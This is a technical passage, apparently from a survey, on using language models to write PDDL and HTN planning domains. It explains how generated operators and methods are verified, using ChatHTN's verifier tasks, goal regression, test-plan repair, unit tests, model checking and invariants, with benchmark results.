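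The dataset also put the hierarchical mode at a disadvantage. PlanBench describes the actions, the starting situation and the goal, all of which translate directly into PDDL. It contains no tasks or methods, so Gemini had to invent a hierarchy and then turn the goal into a list of initial tasks. A fairer test would describe a procedure in English and ask for methods that follow it. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model, and it had no chance to correct errors that the parser or planner reported. The models in *TEXT2WORLD* fixed many such errors when given a few rounds of correction.

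The figures show that a hierarchical file can fail in more ways before anyone can check what it means. Of the models that the program could assemble, the planner loaded 61% in flat mode and 3% in hierarchical mode. But these failures are errors that tools detect. The experiment did not measure how often a language model writes a loadable method that leaves out a necessary subtask.

### When a mismatch is not an error

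All the scores for operators use the reference model as the ground truth. In Blocksworld, the usual reference has four operators: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Another author might write operators that move a block from one place to another in a single step. Both descriptions are faithful, but they have no actions in common, so VAL would reject plans from one domain when checking them against the other, and HDE would be zero. The benchmarks avoid this by prescribing the actions in advance. Someone who needs a new domain model has no such list and has to choose the actions too.

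Puerta-Merino and colleagues conclude that reference models would not have solved their problem of recognising incorrect plans. A generated plan that differs from the reference plan may come from a sound alternative model, and an identical plan may come from a model of a different task with the same solution. They suggest building datasets that pair English descriptions with reference hierarchies, and testing models through agents that act in simulated worlds. In a simulation, it doesn't matter how the author divided up the actions, as long as the plan can be translated into the simulator's commands.

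Even when the actions are fixed, a description may fit several models. One domain in *ALPSBench* concerns firefighters who clear debris and rescue civilians. Its fullest description of picking up debris requires debris at the location and a firefighter who isn't already carrying debris. Neither that description nor the domain summary specifies whether a firefighter carrying a civilian can also pick up debris. The reference must permit or forbid this, and a language model that guesses the other way loses points.

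To help find similar examples, a language model in *SPAR* rewrote the drone description in general terms, and the flight that "costs one unit of energy" became an action that increases a value. That is correct if the domain keeps a running total of the energy used, but wrong if it tracks the energy left in the battery. The action needs an energy precondition only if the domain tracks the battery.

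Hu and colleagues tested how much such gaps matter by rewriting their descriptions to state the preconditions and effects. GPT-4o's results can be compared directly because 75.2% of its files parsed with either version. Its F1 score rose from 56.4% to 65.1% for preconditions and from 56.7% to 65.2% for effects. Among the files that parsed, that works out to about 75% before and 87% after, so adding the missing information removed roughly half of GPT-4o's shortfall on those files. It is debatable whether to count that half as the language model's errors, because an expert with the original descriptions would also have had to guess some of the information, although an expert could have asked. The other half is harder to excuse because the rewritten descriptions stated the preconditions and effects.

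The reference domains can also be wrong. Those in *TEXT2WORLD* came from public files, and a parser doesn't check whether an operator describes its subject correctly. A language model that corrected a bad operator would score lower than one that reproduced the mistake.

Someone who will carry out the plans needs to know whether the generated model accepts plans that would fail in the intended environment. The floor-cleaning operator's treatment of "clear" does harm only if the two-robot problem comes up, but in that case the operator is wrong even if it matches the reference exactly. A mismatch with the reference is a reason to look more closely, and over-permissive mismatches deserve attention first.

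This judgement is harder for methods. Suppose the reference has the truck complete one delivery before starting the next, and a language model writes a method that collects both packages before delivering either. Neither hierarchy accepts the other's plans, so a comparison of plans would give a score of zero. The method is a mistake if the company wants separate trips, but the reference file doesn't record whether it does.

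## Checking a decomposition against the stated effects of its task

A method can also be judged without a reference hierarchy. If the domain file stated what should be true when each compound task ends, a program could check every decomposition against that statement, whoever wrote the decomposition. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) uses this idea in a planner that lets a language model fill gaps in a set of methods and still gives a guarantee about the resulting plans.

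### Tasks with stated effects

Compound tasks in standard HTN planning are only names. Hogg et al. (2008), in *HTN-MAKER*, gave them meanings because they wanted a program to learn methods from example plans. The program had to recognise which stretch of a plan accomplished a task, so it needed a definition of accomplishing it. That definition is an annotated task. As Hogg (2011), in *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks*, sets it out, an annotated task has preconditions, which must hold before anyone attempts the task, and positive effects, which must hold afterwards. For the truck, one line is enough:

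deliver(p, d): no preconditions; effect at(p, d).

The stated effects are the minimum that a decomposition must achieve. A delivery will usually move the truck as well, but the annotation leaves such side effects open because they differ from one way of delivering to another. Hogg treats the annotation as a contract that every method for the task must fulfil. He argues that writing annotations is trivial compared with writing methods, because it requires defining the task but not thinking of every way to do it.

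Methods that each look reasonable can still fail to achieve a task's stated effects when they are combined. In Hogg's example, a robot arm has to build a pile with block A on B and B on C. One learned method puts B on C, then calls a second task, whose stated effect is only that A is on B. The planner carries out that second task with a method that was learned from a different plan and begins by moving B from C to the table. The second task succeeds, but the pile is only two blocks high.

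One of Hogg's remedies is to end every method with a check that the task's effects hold. ChatHTN's version of this check is the verifier task, an action that has no effects and whose preconditions are the stated effects of the compound task before it. The verifier task for deliver(p1, C) has the precondition at(p1, C), so the planner can apply it only if the package is at C.

### How ChatHTN builds a plan

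ChatHTN starts with operators, annotated tasks, an initial state and whatever methods people have written. It keeps an ordered list of tasks and always works on the first one:

1. If the task is an action, ChatHTN tests its preconditions in the current state. If they hold, it applies the action and moves on to the next task. Otherwise it backtracks.
2. If the task is compound, ChatHTN tries the applicable methods one after another. Each time, it replaces the task with the method's subtasks, followed by a verifier task.
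3. If none of the methods leads to a plan, ChatHTN queries ChatGPT for a sequence of actions. It puts this sequence in place of the task, again followed by a verifier task.
4. If that fails too, ChatHTN returns to an earlier choice. If no choices are left, it reports that it found no plan.

Step 3 takes two queries. The first contains the task with its preconditions and effects, the current state and the operators, and requests a breakdown into steps. The second requests the same steps again, using only the exact operator names. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues found that this worked better than a single query with all the requirements. They also had to add a test for repeated pairs of state and task, because ChatGPT's decompositions could send the planner into an endless loop.

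Suppose the truck domain has no methods, and ChatGPT repeats the mistake described earlier and leaves out the unload. For deliver(p1, C), it returns load(p1, t, A), drive(t, A, C). Both actions are applicable, and they leave the truck at C with p1 inside. The verifier task then requires at(p1, C), which is false, so ChatHTN rejects the decomposition. A standard HTN planner whose only method for deliver had the same omission would accept the plan.

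### Why the plans are sound

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call ChatHTN provably sound, meaning that "any plan it generates correctly achieves the input tasks". ChatHTN returns a plan only when no tasks remain, so every verifier task it inserted must have succeeded. Each verifier task comes directly after the last step of its compound task and has that task's stated effects as its preconditions, so those effects held at that point. The preconditions of every ordinary action also held when ChatHTN applied it. This is true wherever a decomposition came from, so a bad response from ChatGPT can prevent ChatHTN from finding a plan but can't make it accept one whose tasks don't achieve their stated effects.

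When ChatHTN returns a plan π, it has therefore established this:

*If the world starts in s₀, and if every action needs and changes exactly what the operators list for it, then someone can carry out all of π, and the stated effects of each compound task hold at the moment when π completes that task.*

An ordinary HTN verifier establishes that the methods in the domain file permit the plan. ChatHTN does not guarantee this, because ChatGPT's decompositions are not in the file. The guarantee matters if the methods record a company's policy, because a decomposition that skips a required truck inspection can still achieve the task's stated effect of delivering the package.

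A verifier task checks a task's stated effects when that task ends. In the earlier example, where a contract goes to C for a signature and back, an empty plan satisfied the final goal. A verifier task rules out that plan because the contract has to be at C when the first delivery ends. But a later task can still undo the effects of an earlier one. If the decomposition of deliver(p2, C) also carried p1 away from C again, both verifier tasks would still pass. To prevent this, an author can put the two deliveries under a larger task whose stated effects include both packages being at C.

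### Tests with missing methods

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN with GPT-4-turbo in three domains: package logistics, a household robot that cleans and tidies rooms, and a drone that searches for disaster survivors and takes them to safety. For each domain they wrote one problem that involved every compound task. They first removed one method at a time, then all the methods for one task at a time. They ran ChatHTN up to five times on each case because ChatGPT's responses varied even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

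The planner solved the three problems without querying ChatGPT when it had all the methods. When methods were missing, it solved every case within five runs, and all but five cases on the first run. Some of these cases still needed no queries, because the missing method covered only a special situation, such as a task that was already done.

The researchers also made each problem unsolvable by removing a condition. ChatGPT proposed action sequences anyway, and ChatHTN rejected them all.

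| Domain | Queries on the unsolvable problem (no plan found) | Runs needed with no methods for the top-level task |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 4 | 4 |
| Household robot | 3 | 1 |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 2 |

The paper also describes a test with every method removed from every task, but reports no separate result for it. The last column comes close to this test because ChatGPT's decompositions consist only of actions. If the top-level task has no methods, ChatHTN never uses the methods for the tasks below it, so ChatGPT has to write the whole plan, and the only verifier task left is the one for the top-level task.

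The tests used only one problem per domain, so they provide little evidence of how often ChatHTN would succeed elsewhere. The soundness claim is based on the proof, and the tests confirm that the program behaves accordingly.

The researchers were surprised that some plans no longer achieved the effects of their tasks when ChatGPT supplied a few decompositions alongside the hand-written methods. They call these methods "well-crafted", meaning that the methods always produced correct plans when ChatGPT wasn't involved, even without verifier tasks. They don't report how often the failures happened or print an example, but they compare the problem to the one with learned methods in HTN-MAKER.

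In the block example, a hand-written method for the three-block pile is safe as long as every way of putting A on B leaves B where it is. Its author may never have written this condition down, since all the other hand-written methods happened to satisfy it. ChatGPT has no access to this condition. Checking only ChatGPT's decomposition would miss the failure, because A does end up on B. The failure appears one level up, in a task that a hand-written method decomposed. ChatHTN therefore puts a verifier task after every decomposition, including those from hand-written methods.

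### Turning an accepted decomposition into a method

The original ChatHTN does not store ChatGPT's responses, so it must query ChatGPT again for each similar task. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) extends ChatHTN to learn a method each time a decomposition passes its verifier task. It calculates the method's preconditions by goal regression, which works backwards from the effects to what must have been true at the start.

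Hogg gives the rule for one step. If g is the set of conditions that must hold after an action a, and a brings about at least one of them, then the conditions that must hold before it are

g′ = (g \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a).

In words, remove whatever the action brings about and add whatever it needs. Suppose the truck and p1 are both at A, and ChatGPT has decomposed deliver(p1, C) into load, drive and unload. The regression starts from the stated effect, at(p1, C), and takes the last action first:

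| Action | Brings about | Needs | Conditions before the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| unload(p1, t, C) | at(p1, C) | in(p1, t), at(t, C) | in(p1, t), at(t, C) |
| drive(t, A, C) | at(t, C) | at(t, A) | in(p1, t), at(t, A) |
| load(p1, t, A) | in(p1, t) | at(p1, A), at(t, A) | at(p1, A), at(t, A) |

So the sequence works if the package and the truck are both at A. The learner then replaces the particular objects with variables:

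```
(:method m-learned
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?l ?d - location)
  :task (deliver ?p ?d)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?l) (at ?t ?l))
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (load ?p ?t ?l)
    (drive ?t ?l ?d)
    (unload ?p ?t ?d)))
```

The new method works for any package, any truck in the same place as the package, and any destination. It doesn't cover p2, which is at B while the truck is now at C, so ChatHTN has to query ChatGPT once more. A correct response would start with a step that drives the truck to B, and regression would turn the response into a method that works wherever the truck is. After that, the planner could handle any number of deliveries in this domain without ChatGPT.

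Replacing objects with variables can make a learned method too general, which qualifies Xu and Muñoz-Avila's claim that regression guarantees the correctness of the learned methods themselves. Suppose the learner generalizes a plan that loads two packages at A and takes both to C. The regressed preconditions are that ?p, ?q and the truck are all at ?l. If ?p and ?q are the same package, the preconditions can still hold, but the second load fails because the package is already in the truck. Hogg's program has an option that adds conditions requiring the variables to stand for different objects, but the published rule for ChatHTN has no such conditions. The plans are still sound, because ChatHTN tests every action and verifier task again whenever it uses a learned method.

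Xu and Muñoz-Avila compared the planner with and without learning on ten random problems in each of two domains. The logistics problems involved moving five packages among three cities, with plans of more than 50 actions. The search-and-rescue problems had one drone and five survivors. They removed one method at a time and ran each problem three times, deleting the learned methods between problems.

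With learning, the planner queried ChatGPT less often and solved at least as many problems, sometimes more. Each query is another chance for ChatGPT to make a mistake, so reusing the first verified response also helps the planner solve problems.

The success rate was low, with or without learning, when the missing method was the top-level one for moving a package between cities or for the whole search and rescue. In those cases, ChatGPT had to write a long sequence of actions without an error. The verifier tasks kept bad sequences out of the results but can't generate good ones.

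The learned methods could also fail to generalize. A hand-written method for clearing a location rescues one survivor and then calls the same task again, so it works for any number of survivors. The learner produces only fixed sequences of actions. If it learns from a location with two survivors, its method rescues exactly two, and a location with three requires another query.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026) removed that restriction in *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*. Their newer planner, ChatHTN+, starts with no methods and accepts decompositions that contain compound tasks. When run directly on test problems, it used up its limit of 30 queries and failed on the medium and large problems in two of the four domains. The language model sometimes proposed a decomposition that achieved the current task but led to a dead end much later,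 and the planner had to backtrack one step at a time to find the bad choice.

The researchers had more success when they had the model solve very small problems first. They checked each solution against the operators and the task's effects, split it into a series of easier exercises, and had the planner learn methods from these exercises, starting with the lowest-level tasks. Methods learned from problems with a few dozen facts then worked on problems with up to about 2,000 facts. People still supplied the operators and the annotations.

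### What the proof takes on trust

A verifier task checks the state the planner computed, so it is only as reliable as the operators. With the faulty drive operator, ChatHTN would send ChatGPT a state in which the truck is in two places. ChatGPT might sensibly start the second delivery from the place the truck has left, and the verifier task would still pass.

ChatHTN avoids some of this danger because people wrote its operators, and its instructions to ChatGPT prohibit inventing new ones. People also wrote the axioms, which are small Python functions that define one condition in terms of others. For example, a house is clean if every room in it is clean. But if the list of rooms in the initial state leaves out the cellar, the planner will treat the house as clean even when nobody has cleaned the cellar.

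The stated effects also have to be right. Xu and Muñoz-Avila give the planner a "termination method" for every task, which does nothing if the task's stated effects already hold. In the search-and-rescue domain, the printed condition for the task checkSurvivors(loc) is that no survivor is at loc, so the planner can complete the task without taking any action whenever the location has no survivors.

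Suppose that Maria is the only survivor at a location called Zulu, the drone is at the safe haven, and ChatGPT decomposes checkSurvivors(Zulu) into two actions:

fly(drone, safeHaven, Zulu), pickUpSurvivor(drone, Maria, Zulu).

If picking Maria up removes the fact that she is at Zulu, as one would expect, then nobody is at Zulu afterward and the verifier task passes. But Maria is still aboard the drone, and the stated effect does not require anyone to take her to the safe haven. The learner would also try to store the decomposition as a method.

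The hand-written method for this task avoids the problem because it calls rescueSurvivor, whose stated effect puts the survivor at the safe haven. A larger task containing checkSurvivors might also have an effect that reveals the omission. But the failed check would show only that something went wrong, and the planner would have to backtrack to find where.

The annotation itself is hard to repair. The natural wording would be "everyone who was at Zulu is now at the safe haven", but a stated effect describes only the state at the end of the task, and by then the file no longer records who was at Zulu.

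A decomposition can achieve the stated effect and still have harmful side effects. Suppose the truck has room for one package and is at B, carrying p1 to another customer. For deliver(p2, C), ChatGPT could propose unloading p1 at B, loading p2, driving to C and unloading p2. The effect at(p2, C) holds, so the verifier task passes even though p1 is left behind at B. An author could add "whatever else was in the truck is still there" to the annotation, but would have to anticipate every other side effect that matters too. The difficulty of stating everything that an activity leaves unchanged is called the frame problem. It doesn't arise for operators, because any fact not listed in an operator's effects stays the same, whereas facts not listed in an annotation may change.

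The problem is worse for a task that changes no recorded fact. If "inspect the truck" has no stated effects, its termination method has no preconditions, so the planner can always skip the inspection. The author would have to add a fact such as inspected(t) and decide which actions make it false again, so that an inspection last month doesn't count for today's trip.

### When a language model writes the operators and annotations too

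ChatHTN's guarantee is conditional and holds whoever writes the domain, but much of its value came from the people who wrote the operators and task effects. In *Multi-Pass LLM Compilation for HTN Domain Authoring*, by Jacopin and Takahashi, a language model does nearly all of this work. It starts from a collection of software tools and writes the actions with their preconditions and effects, the methods and some initial states. A verifier task added to such a domain would compare one part of the language model's output with another.

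The comparison is still useful because a language model that omits the unload step from a method may well state correctly that a delivered package should be at its destination, and the verifier task will then expose the contradiction. The check works whenever the two parts contain different mistakes, but fails when both come from the same misreading. Suppose the English description reads "a delivery is complete when the truck reaches the customer". A language model could take this literally, give `deliver` the effect `at(t, d)`, and write a method that never unloads anything. The method and the annotation would agree, so every plan would pass even though the packages were still in the truck.

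A person could catch this mistake quickly, because the annotation is a single line and doesn't mention the package. Annotations are generally short enough to review. The logistics domain for ChatHTN, for example, has three compound tasks, and the main effect of each is that a package is at its destination. If a language model writes everything, reviewing the annotations is probably the best use of an expert's first few minutes, because each corrected effect then constrains every decomposition of that task.

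Checking the operators takes more work. The 41 that GPT-4 wrote for Guan and colleagues had 433 parameters, preconditions and effects in total, and annotating tasks does not reduce that number. If an operator is missing a delete effect, the verifier task will check a correct annotation against a state that wrongly keeps the fact the operator should have deleted.

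## Tests, critics and repair for a generated domain model

Anyone reviewing hundreds of preconditions and effects will want programs to find as many errors as possible first. The usual checks differ in what they require besides the domain file. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, with their results for the truck domain whose drive operator leaves the truck at its old location.

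| Check | What it needs besides the domain | An error it catches | Result for the faulty drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Nothing | An unbalanced bracket | Passes |
| Types and consistency | Sometimes a problem file | A package where a truck belongs | Passes |
| Solvability | Problem files | An unload that puts the package nowhere | Passes |
| Language-model critic | A description, often a plan | A step that makes no sense | Depends on the critic and the plan |
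| Test plans | Plans that must succeed or fail | Whatever the plans exercise | Fails if a suitable plan must fail |
| Model checking, invariants | A stated property | Any violation of the property | Fails if the property covers truck locations |

### Parsing, types and solvability

Software can force a language model to write grammatical PDDL by blocking every word that would break the grammar. Kagitha, Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *Addressing the Challenges of Planning Language Generation*, tried this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Blocksworld. None of the output had syntax errors, but 98% of it had semantic errors. They suspect that the strict grammar made the content worse, so 98% is not a typical rate. Still, the result shows that a successful parse is weak evidence that a domain is correct. The faulty drive operator parses because an operator with a missing effect is still grammatical.

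Type and consistency checks compare the parts of the file with each other. In *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models* (Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote a domain and a problem together, and a program then checked them for 15 kinds of error. Wrong types made up 37% of the errors it found and undeclared parameters another 26%. First drafts averaged 11 errors for Gripper, a simple domain with three actions, and 119 for Tyreworld. The program sent GPT-4 a description of each error and a suggested fix, and 24 of 25 runs reached zero errors within 15 rounds.

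A few of these checks come closer to testing the meaning of the domain. One looks for goal facts that no operator can produce, which would catch an unload operator without its add effect. The program doesn't flag the faulty drive operator, because its types match, its parameters are declared and unload can still produce the goal.

The next step is to run a planner. In the same experiment, Fast Downward reached the goal in all 15 runs on the three simpler domains, but in only one of five runs on Tyreworld. Smirnov and colleagues count a domain as valid for a problem if the resulting plan uses every operator. The faulty truck domain meets this requirement, because any plan for the two packages has to load, drive and unload. Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee correctness, but present them as a way to save human effort. They estimate that correcting a generated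 domain takes a few minutes, compared with hours to write one from scratch.

In a domain without negation, testing solvability can't expose over-permissive errors, because every plan that works in the correct domain still works. The faulty drive action, which allows 70 shortest plans instead of two, if anything makes a plan easier to find. A loop that requests revisions until the planner succeeds can introduce such errors, because dropping a necessary precondition is one way to make a problem solvable.

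Some pipelines for hierarchical domains also measure success this way. *Enhancing HTN planning with large language models and case-based retrieval* reports a plan for more than 87% of 425 tasks in over 130 domains, after several layers of validation. Puerta-Merino and colleagues measured only 0.75% with an older model and no corrections. But a delivery method that leaves out the unload also produces a plan, so we can't tell from the 87% how many of the plans achieved the purpose of their tasks.

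### Critics that read plans

Unlike these programs, a language model can contribute general knowledge about trucks. In *FixMyPlan*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu (2025) propose using such knowledge to find errors in domains that are solvable but wrong. Their example is a Blocksworld unstack operator that lacks its effect on "arm-empty", the fact that the robot's hand is free. Unstacking a block normally deletes this fact. Without the deletion, the robot could pick up one block after another without putting any down.

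Their system has four steps:

1. A language model translates the plan into English, listing the preconditions and effects of each action.
2. It examines each action and judges whether the plan makes sense.
3. If it rejects the plan, it compares the domain with the description and suggests a correction.
4. It rewrites the domain, and the planner tries again.

The paper describes planned experiments but reports no results. The truck example shows how the idea could work. In the faulty plan, the truck drives to B, loads p2 there and then loads p1 at A. A reader who knows that a truck can't be in two places at once would object to the third action.

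The critic could also miss the error. In the faulty model, the truck is still at A, so the English translation may list that precondition as satisfied, and the critic may accept this. The critic also sees only the plan that the planner returned. If that plan is one of the two that really work, it contains no error for the critic to find, and the faulty operator stays in the model.

Older tests of language models as judges were discouraging. The judge in Hu and colleagues' experiment was about as accurate as random guessing. *LLMs for AI planning* found that GPT-4 could fix some minor faults but could not reliably handle errors involving several parts of a domain.

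### How often accepted files were wrong

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (September 2026) combines a critic with the earlier checks and measures how often the combination accepts a wrong file. The pipeline starts with a correct domain and an English description of one problem. The language model writes only the problem file, which is easier than writing operators.

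The pipeline accepts a file if it parses, fits the domain's types and predicates, leads to a plan that VAL confirms, and passes review by a language-model critic. Otherwise it sends the problems found back to the model that wrote the file, which gets three attempts in all. Afterwards, the researchers compared the files with reference versions that the pipeline had no access to. For three domains, a program could test semantic equivalence, which ignores differences in object names and in how completely a goal specifies the desired state.

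They used problems from two collections, Planetarium and AutoPlanBench, with and without a worked example in the prompt. The counts below follow from their published rates:

| Model and problems | Completed | Accepted | Accepted but not equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini, Planetarium | 60 | 30 | 14 to 18 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, Planetarium, with example | 60 | 35 | 12 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, AutoPlanBench | 57 | 44 | 7 |
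| gpt-4.1-mini, AutoPlanBench, with example | 56 | 42 | 11 |
| gpt-5.5, Planetarium | 59 | 59 | 4 |
| gpt-5.5, Planetarium, with example | 58 | 57 | 1 |
| opus-4.7, Planetarium, both prompts | 120 | 120 | 0 |

With gpt-4.1-mini, between 16% and 60% of the accepted files were wrong by this measure. With stronger models, almost none were, and neither gpt-5.5 nor opus-4.7 produced a non-equivalent file on the AutoPlanBench problems. The improvement probably comes more from better first drafts than from better checking, since over 90% of the stronger models' files on these problems passed at the first attempt.

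The gap was much wider for problems with durations or numerical quantities. The pipeline accepted 98% of gpt-5.5's files when the prompt had no example, but only 7% matched the reference. The researchers had no test of semantic equivalence for these problems. Their strict structural comparison also fails files that express the same problem differently, so the true error rate is unknown. Some mismatches were real errors, though. One description asked for a rover to collect a soil sample with as few recharges as possible. The file that gpt-4.1-mini wrote left out the request to minimise recharges, and the critic accepted it.

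The researchers also read 24 of gpt-4.1-mini's outputs themselves, 12 that the critic had accepted and 12 that it had rejected. Three of the accepted outputs were unfaithful to the description, and eight of the rejected ones were faithful. One objection was that a crate could not be "clear" while resting on another crate, although "clear" means only that nothing is on top of it. Such objections can make the output worse because the model then revises it to address them. On one set of problems, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% during repair.

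VAL did not change the acceptance rates. In every set-up, it confirmed as many plans as the planner found. This is expected, because VAL checked the plans against the same files the planner had used.

### Repair from plans that must succeed or fail

Test plans add information from outside the domain file. A positive test is a plan that must run and reach its goal. A negative test is a plan that must fail, together with the position of the first action that should be impossible. *Domain repair* means finding a set of edits that make the domain pass every test. Each edit adds or removes one precondition or effect, using only predicates and parameters already available to the operator.

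The six-action plan that loads p1 at A after the truck has left is a good negative test for the faulty drive action, with the plan's third action marked as impossible. The only single edit that makes the domain pass this test is the correct one, which adds at(t, x) to the delete effects of drive. But someone had to know that the plan should fail, because positive tests can't expose this error.

Often several repairs pass the same tests. Suppose drive is correct, but load does not remove the package from the ground. The negative test is to load p1 at A twice in a row, with the second action marked as impossible, and the positive test is the correct six-action plan. Two single edits pass both tests:

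- Load deletes at(p, l), so the package leaves the ground.
- Load gains the precondition "not in(p, t)", so nobody can load a package that is already in the truck.

The first edit is the intended correction. With the second, p1 is still on the ground at A after the truck delivers it to C, so the truck can go back and load it again. The tests give the same results for both edits, so choosing between them requires knowing what "load" means.

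In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) compared a symbolic repair method with 15 language models, nearly all of them open-weight. They used 12 competition domains that Bercher and other colleagues had corrupted for an earlier study by randomly adding and removing preconditions and effects. The symbolic method runs the tests, lists the edits that could fix each failure and picks the smallest set that fixes them all. It repeats this until every test passes.

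The researchers scored each method by the share of tests its repaired domain passed and by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of proposed edits that were right) and recall (the share of true corrections that the method proposed).

| Method | Model saw the tests | F1 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic repair | Yes | 0.49 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.38 | 27% |
| GLM 5.2, high reasoning effort | No | 0.87 | 82% |
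| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning effort | Yes | 0.82 | 92% |

The symbolic method's repairs pass every test by construction, but it found only 41% of the true corrections on average. It ignores names, so it would choose between the two repairs of load arbitrarily. It also prefers the smallest repair, so if a domain has two errors and one edit is enough to pass the tests, the other error stays.

GLM 5.2 had the opposite problem. It received only the corrupted domain and inferred what each operator was supposed to do from names such as "load". This worked very well, but a nearly correct repair can still fail many tests. Suppose a domain needs ten edits, and a language model proposes nine of them and no wrong ones. Its F1 score is 0.95, but if the missing edit concerns an operator that every positive plan uses, all those plans may still fail. On Thoughtful, a domain based on a solitaire card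 game, GLM 5.2's repaired domain passed only 6% of the tests.

Including the tests in the prompt helped less than one might expect. GLM 5.2's F1 score at default effort dropped from 0.85 to 0.78 when they were included. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that reasoning about many long plans at once is difficult and can exceed the amount of text a model can handle. DeepSeek V4 Pro did better on tests at high effort but passed only 6% on Thoughtful.

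They recommend combining the methods by having a language model rank the plausible edits and a symbolic program ensure that the result passes every test. Their experiment did not include this combination, but it suits the load example well. The symbolic program would narrow the choice to two edits, and the language model would probably choose the right one.

The F1 scores may overstate performance on generated domains. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher point out that the competition domains are public, so the models may have remembered the originals. Random corruption also leaves an operator's name and the rest of the file as good clues to what is missing. A language model that misreads a description may write names and operators that agree with each other, leaving no such clue.

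### Unit tests for generated code

The same approach works without PDDL. In *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes two Python functions, a successor function that lists the states one action can reach and a goal test that checks whether a state meets the goal. An ordinary search program then uses them to find solutions. In an earlier version, an expert criticised the code. The automated system, AutoToS, replaces the expert's comments with unit test results.

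One of its domains is the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The tests include examples of each of these kinds:

- *Goal tests*: the state [24] is a goal, but [24, 1] is not, because one number is left over.
- *Completeness tests*: from [6, 4], the successors must include [24], [2] and [-2].
- *Partial soundness test*: every successor must have exactly one number fewer than the state before it.

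When a test fails, AutoToS gives the language model the state that caused the failure and asks it to explain the mistake and revise the code. In one example, the function turned [1, 1, 4, 6] into [6, 5], which combines two moves into one. The soundness test catches this because the new state is two numbers shorter instead of one.

Cao and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on five kinds of problem, allowing at most ten requests per function. For each kind, most of the models wrote code that solved all the test instances in at least one of five trials. This is a strong result for older models, and it required only a handful of tests per domain.

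The partial soundness test is especially useful for catching over-permissive errors because it checks every transition that the search generates, whereas a positive test plan checks only one path through the domain. For the truck, the test would check that no successor state has the truck in two places, and the faulty drive action would fail it at its first use.

Passing the tests doesn't prove the code sound, so Cao and colleagues validated every solution separately. They could do this because they chose well-understood problems, such as Blocksworld and the 24 Game, for which a correct validator is easy to write. A new domain has no such validator, because the rules it would enforce are the ones the language model is writing.

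### Properties that must always hold

A person who can't list all the good and bad plans may still be able to state a rule that every plan must obey. A *model checker* is a program that searches a model's reachable states for violations of such a rule. Shrinah and Eder apply model checking to planning domains and argue that the search should take the planner's goal into account. In their microwave example, starting the oven with the door open causes an error. An ordinary model checker would report this, but a planner asked to heat food would not return that sequence because it does not produce heat. A designer who tries to remove such a false alarm may restrict the domain unnecessarily.

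Their method looks only for plans that break the rule on the way to the goal. If p is a rule that must hold in every state, g is the goal and F means "at some point", the model checker receives the claim

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g),

which means that no sequence both breaks the rule and reaches the goal. The method also blocks all actions once the goal holds, so that later violations don't count. Any counterexample to the claim is a plan that a planner might return.

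For the truck, p could be "t is never in two places". In the two-package problem, every plan has to drive the truck away from A. In the faulty domain this leaves the truck in two places, so the model checker would find a counterexample. However, each check covers only one initial state and one goal, while a domain file may serve thousands of problems.

The argument for considering the goal is also weaker when the rule describes a physical impossibility. If a truck can be in two places at once, that is evidence of a bad operator, even if no plan for today's deliveries relies on it. A more general check is available for such rules.

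A *state invariant* is a property that holds in the initial state and in every state that actions can reach from it. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* gives the example that every nut is either tightened or loose. A property that holds initially is an invariant if every operator preserves it. The correct drive operator removes one location for the truck and adds one, so a truck that starts in exactly one place stays in exactly one place. Load and unload do not affect the truck's location. The faulty drive operator breaks the invariant because it adds a location without removing one. The check needs no plan or goal, and it covers every problem in which each truck starts in one place.

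Other errors preserve the obvious invariants. One such invariant is that each package is either in one truck or at one place. Suppose the unload action does not require the truck to be at the place of unloading. A truck at A could then unload a package at C, and the invariant would still hold because the package leaves the truck and ends up at one place. To catch this error, the author needs a rule about the change itself, such as "a package that leaves a truck is wherever the truck is".

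Programs can extract invariants from a domain, so people don't have to think of every one themselves. In *A Requirements Engineering-Driven Methodology for Planning Domain Generation via LLMs*, Casciani, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) combine automatic extraction with revision by a language model, for a humanoid robot that can hold only a limited amount in its hands. They report that experts and a language model judged the resulting domains semantically sound. But a program can find only invariants that hold in the generated domain, so the list for the faulty truck domain would not include "each truck is in one place". A reviewer would have to notice that it was missing.

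### When one model writes the domain, the tests and the critique

All the stronger checks need something from outside the domain file, whether a test plan, a rule or a judgement. It is tempting to have a language model supply that as well. Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *UniDomain*, do this on a large scale, building small PDDL domains from 12,393 videos of robot arms at work. A model that can process images drafts the operators from still frames, and a language model revises them. Each domain then has to pass two checks:

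1. A language model writes five test problems, and a planner must solve at least three.
2. Another language model reads the plan for the hardest problem that the planner solved and looks for steps that defy common sense, such as stacking an object on itself.

If a domain fails, the language model revises it, and the system discards the domain after five unsuccessful rounds.

In the first check, Ye and colleagues sensibly hide the operators from the model that writes the test problems, so it can't adjust the problems to fit a faulty operator. But the model still sees the predicates along with the task, so its problems can inherit errors in the predicates. If the truck has room for only one package and the domain has no predicate for a full truck, none of the test problems can describe the truck as full.

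They ran this process on 40 videos and counted how many domains passed both checks. Only 28% passed when the language model wrote the whole domain in a single query. Since the process revises domains until they pass the same two checks, the pass rate can't reveal errors that the checks miss.

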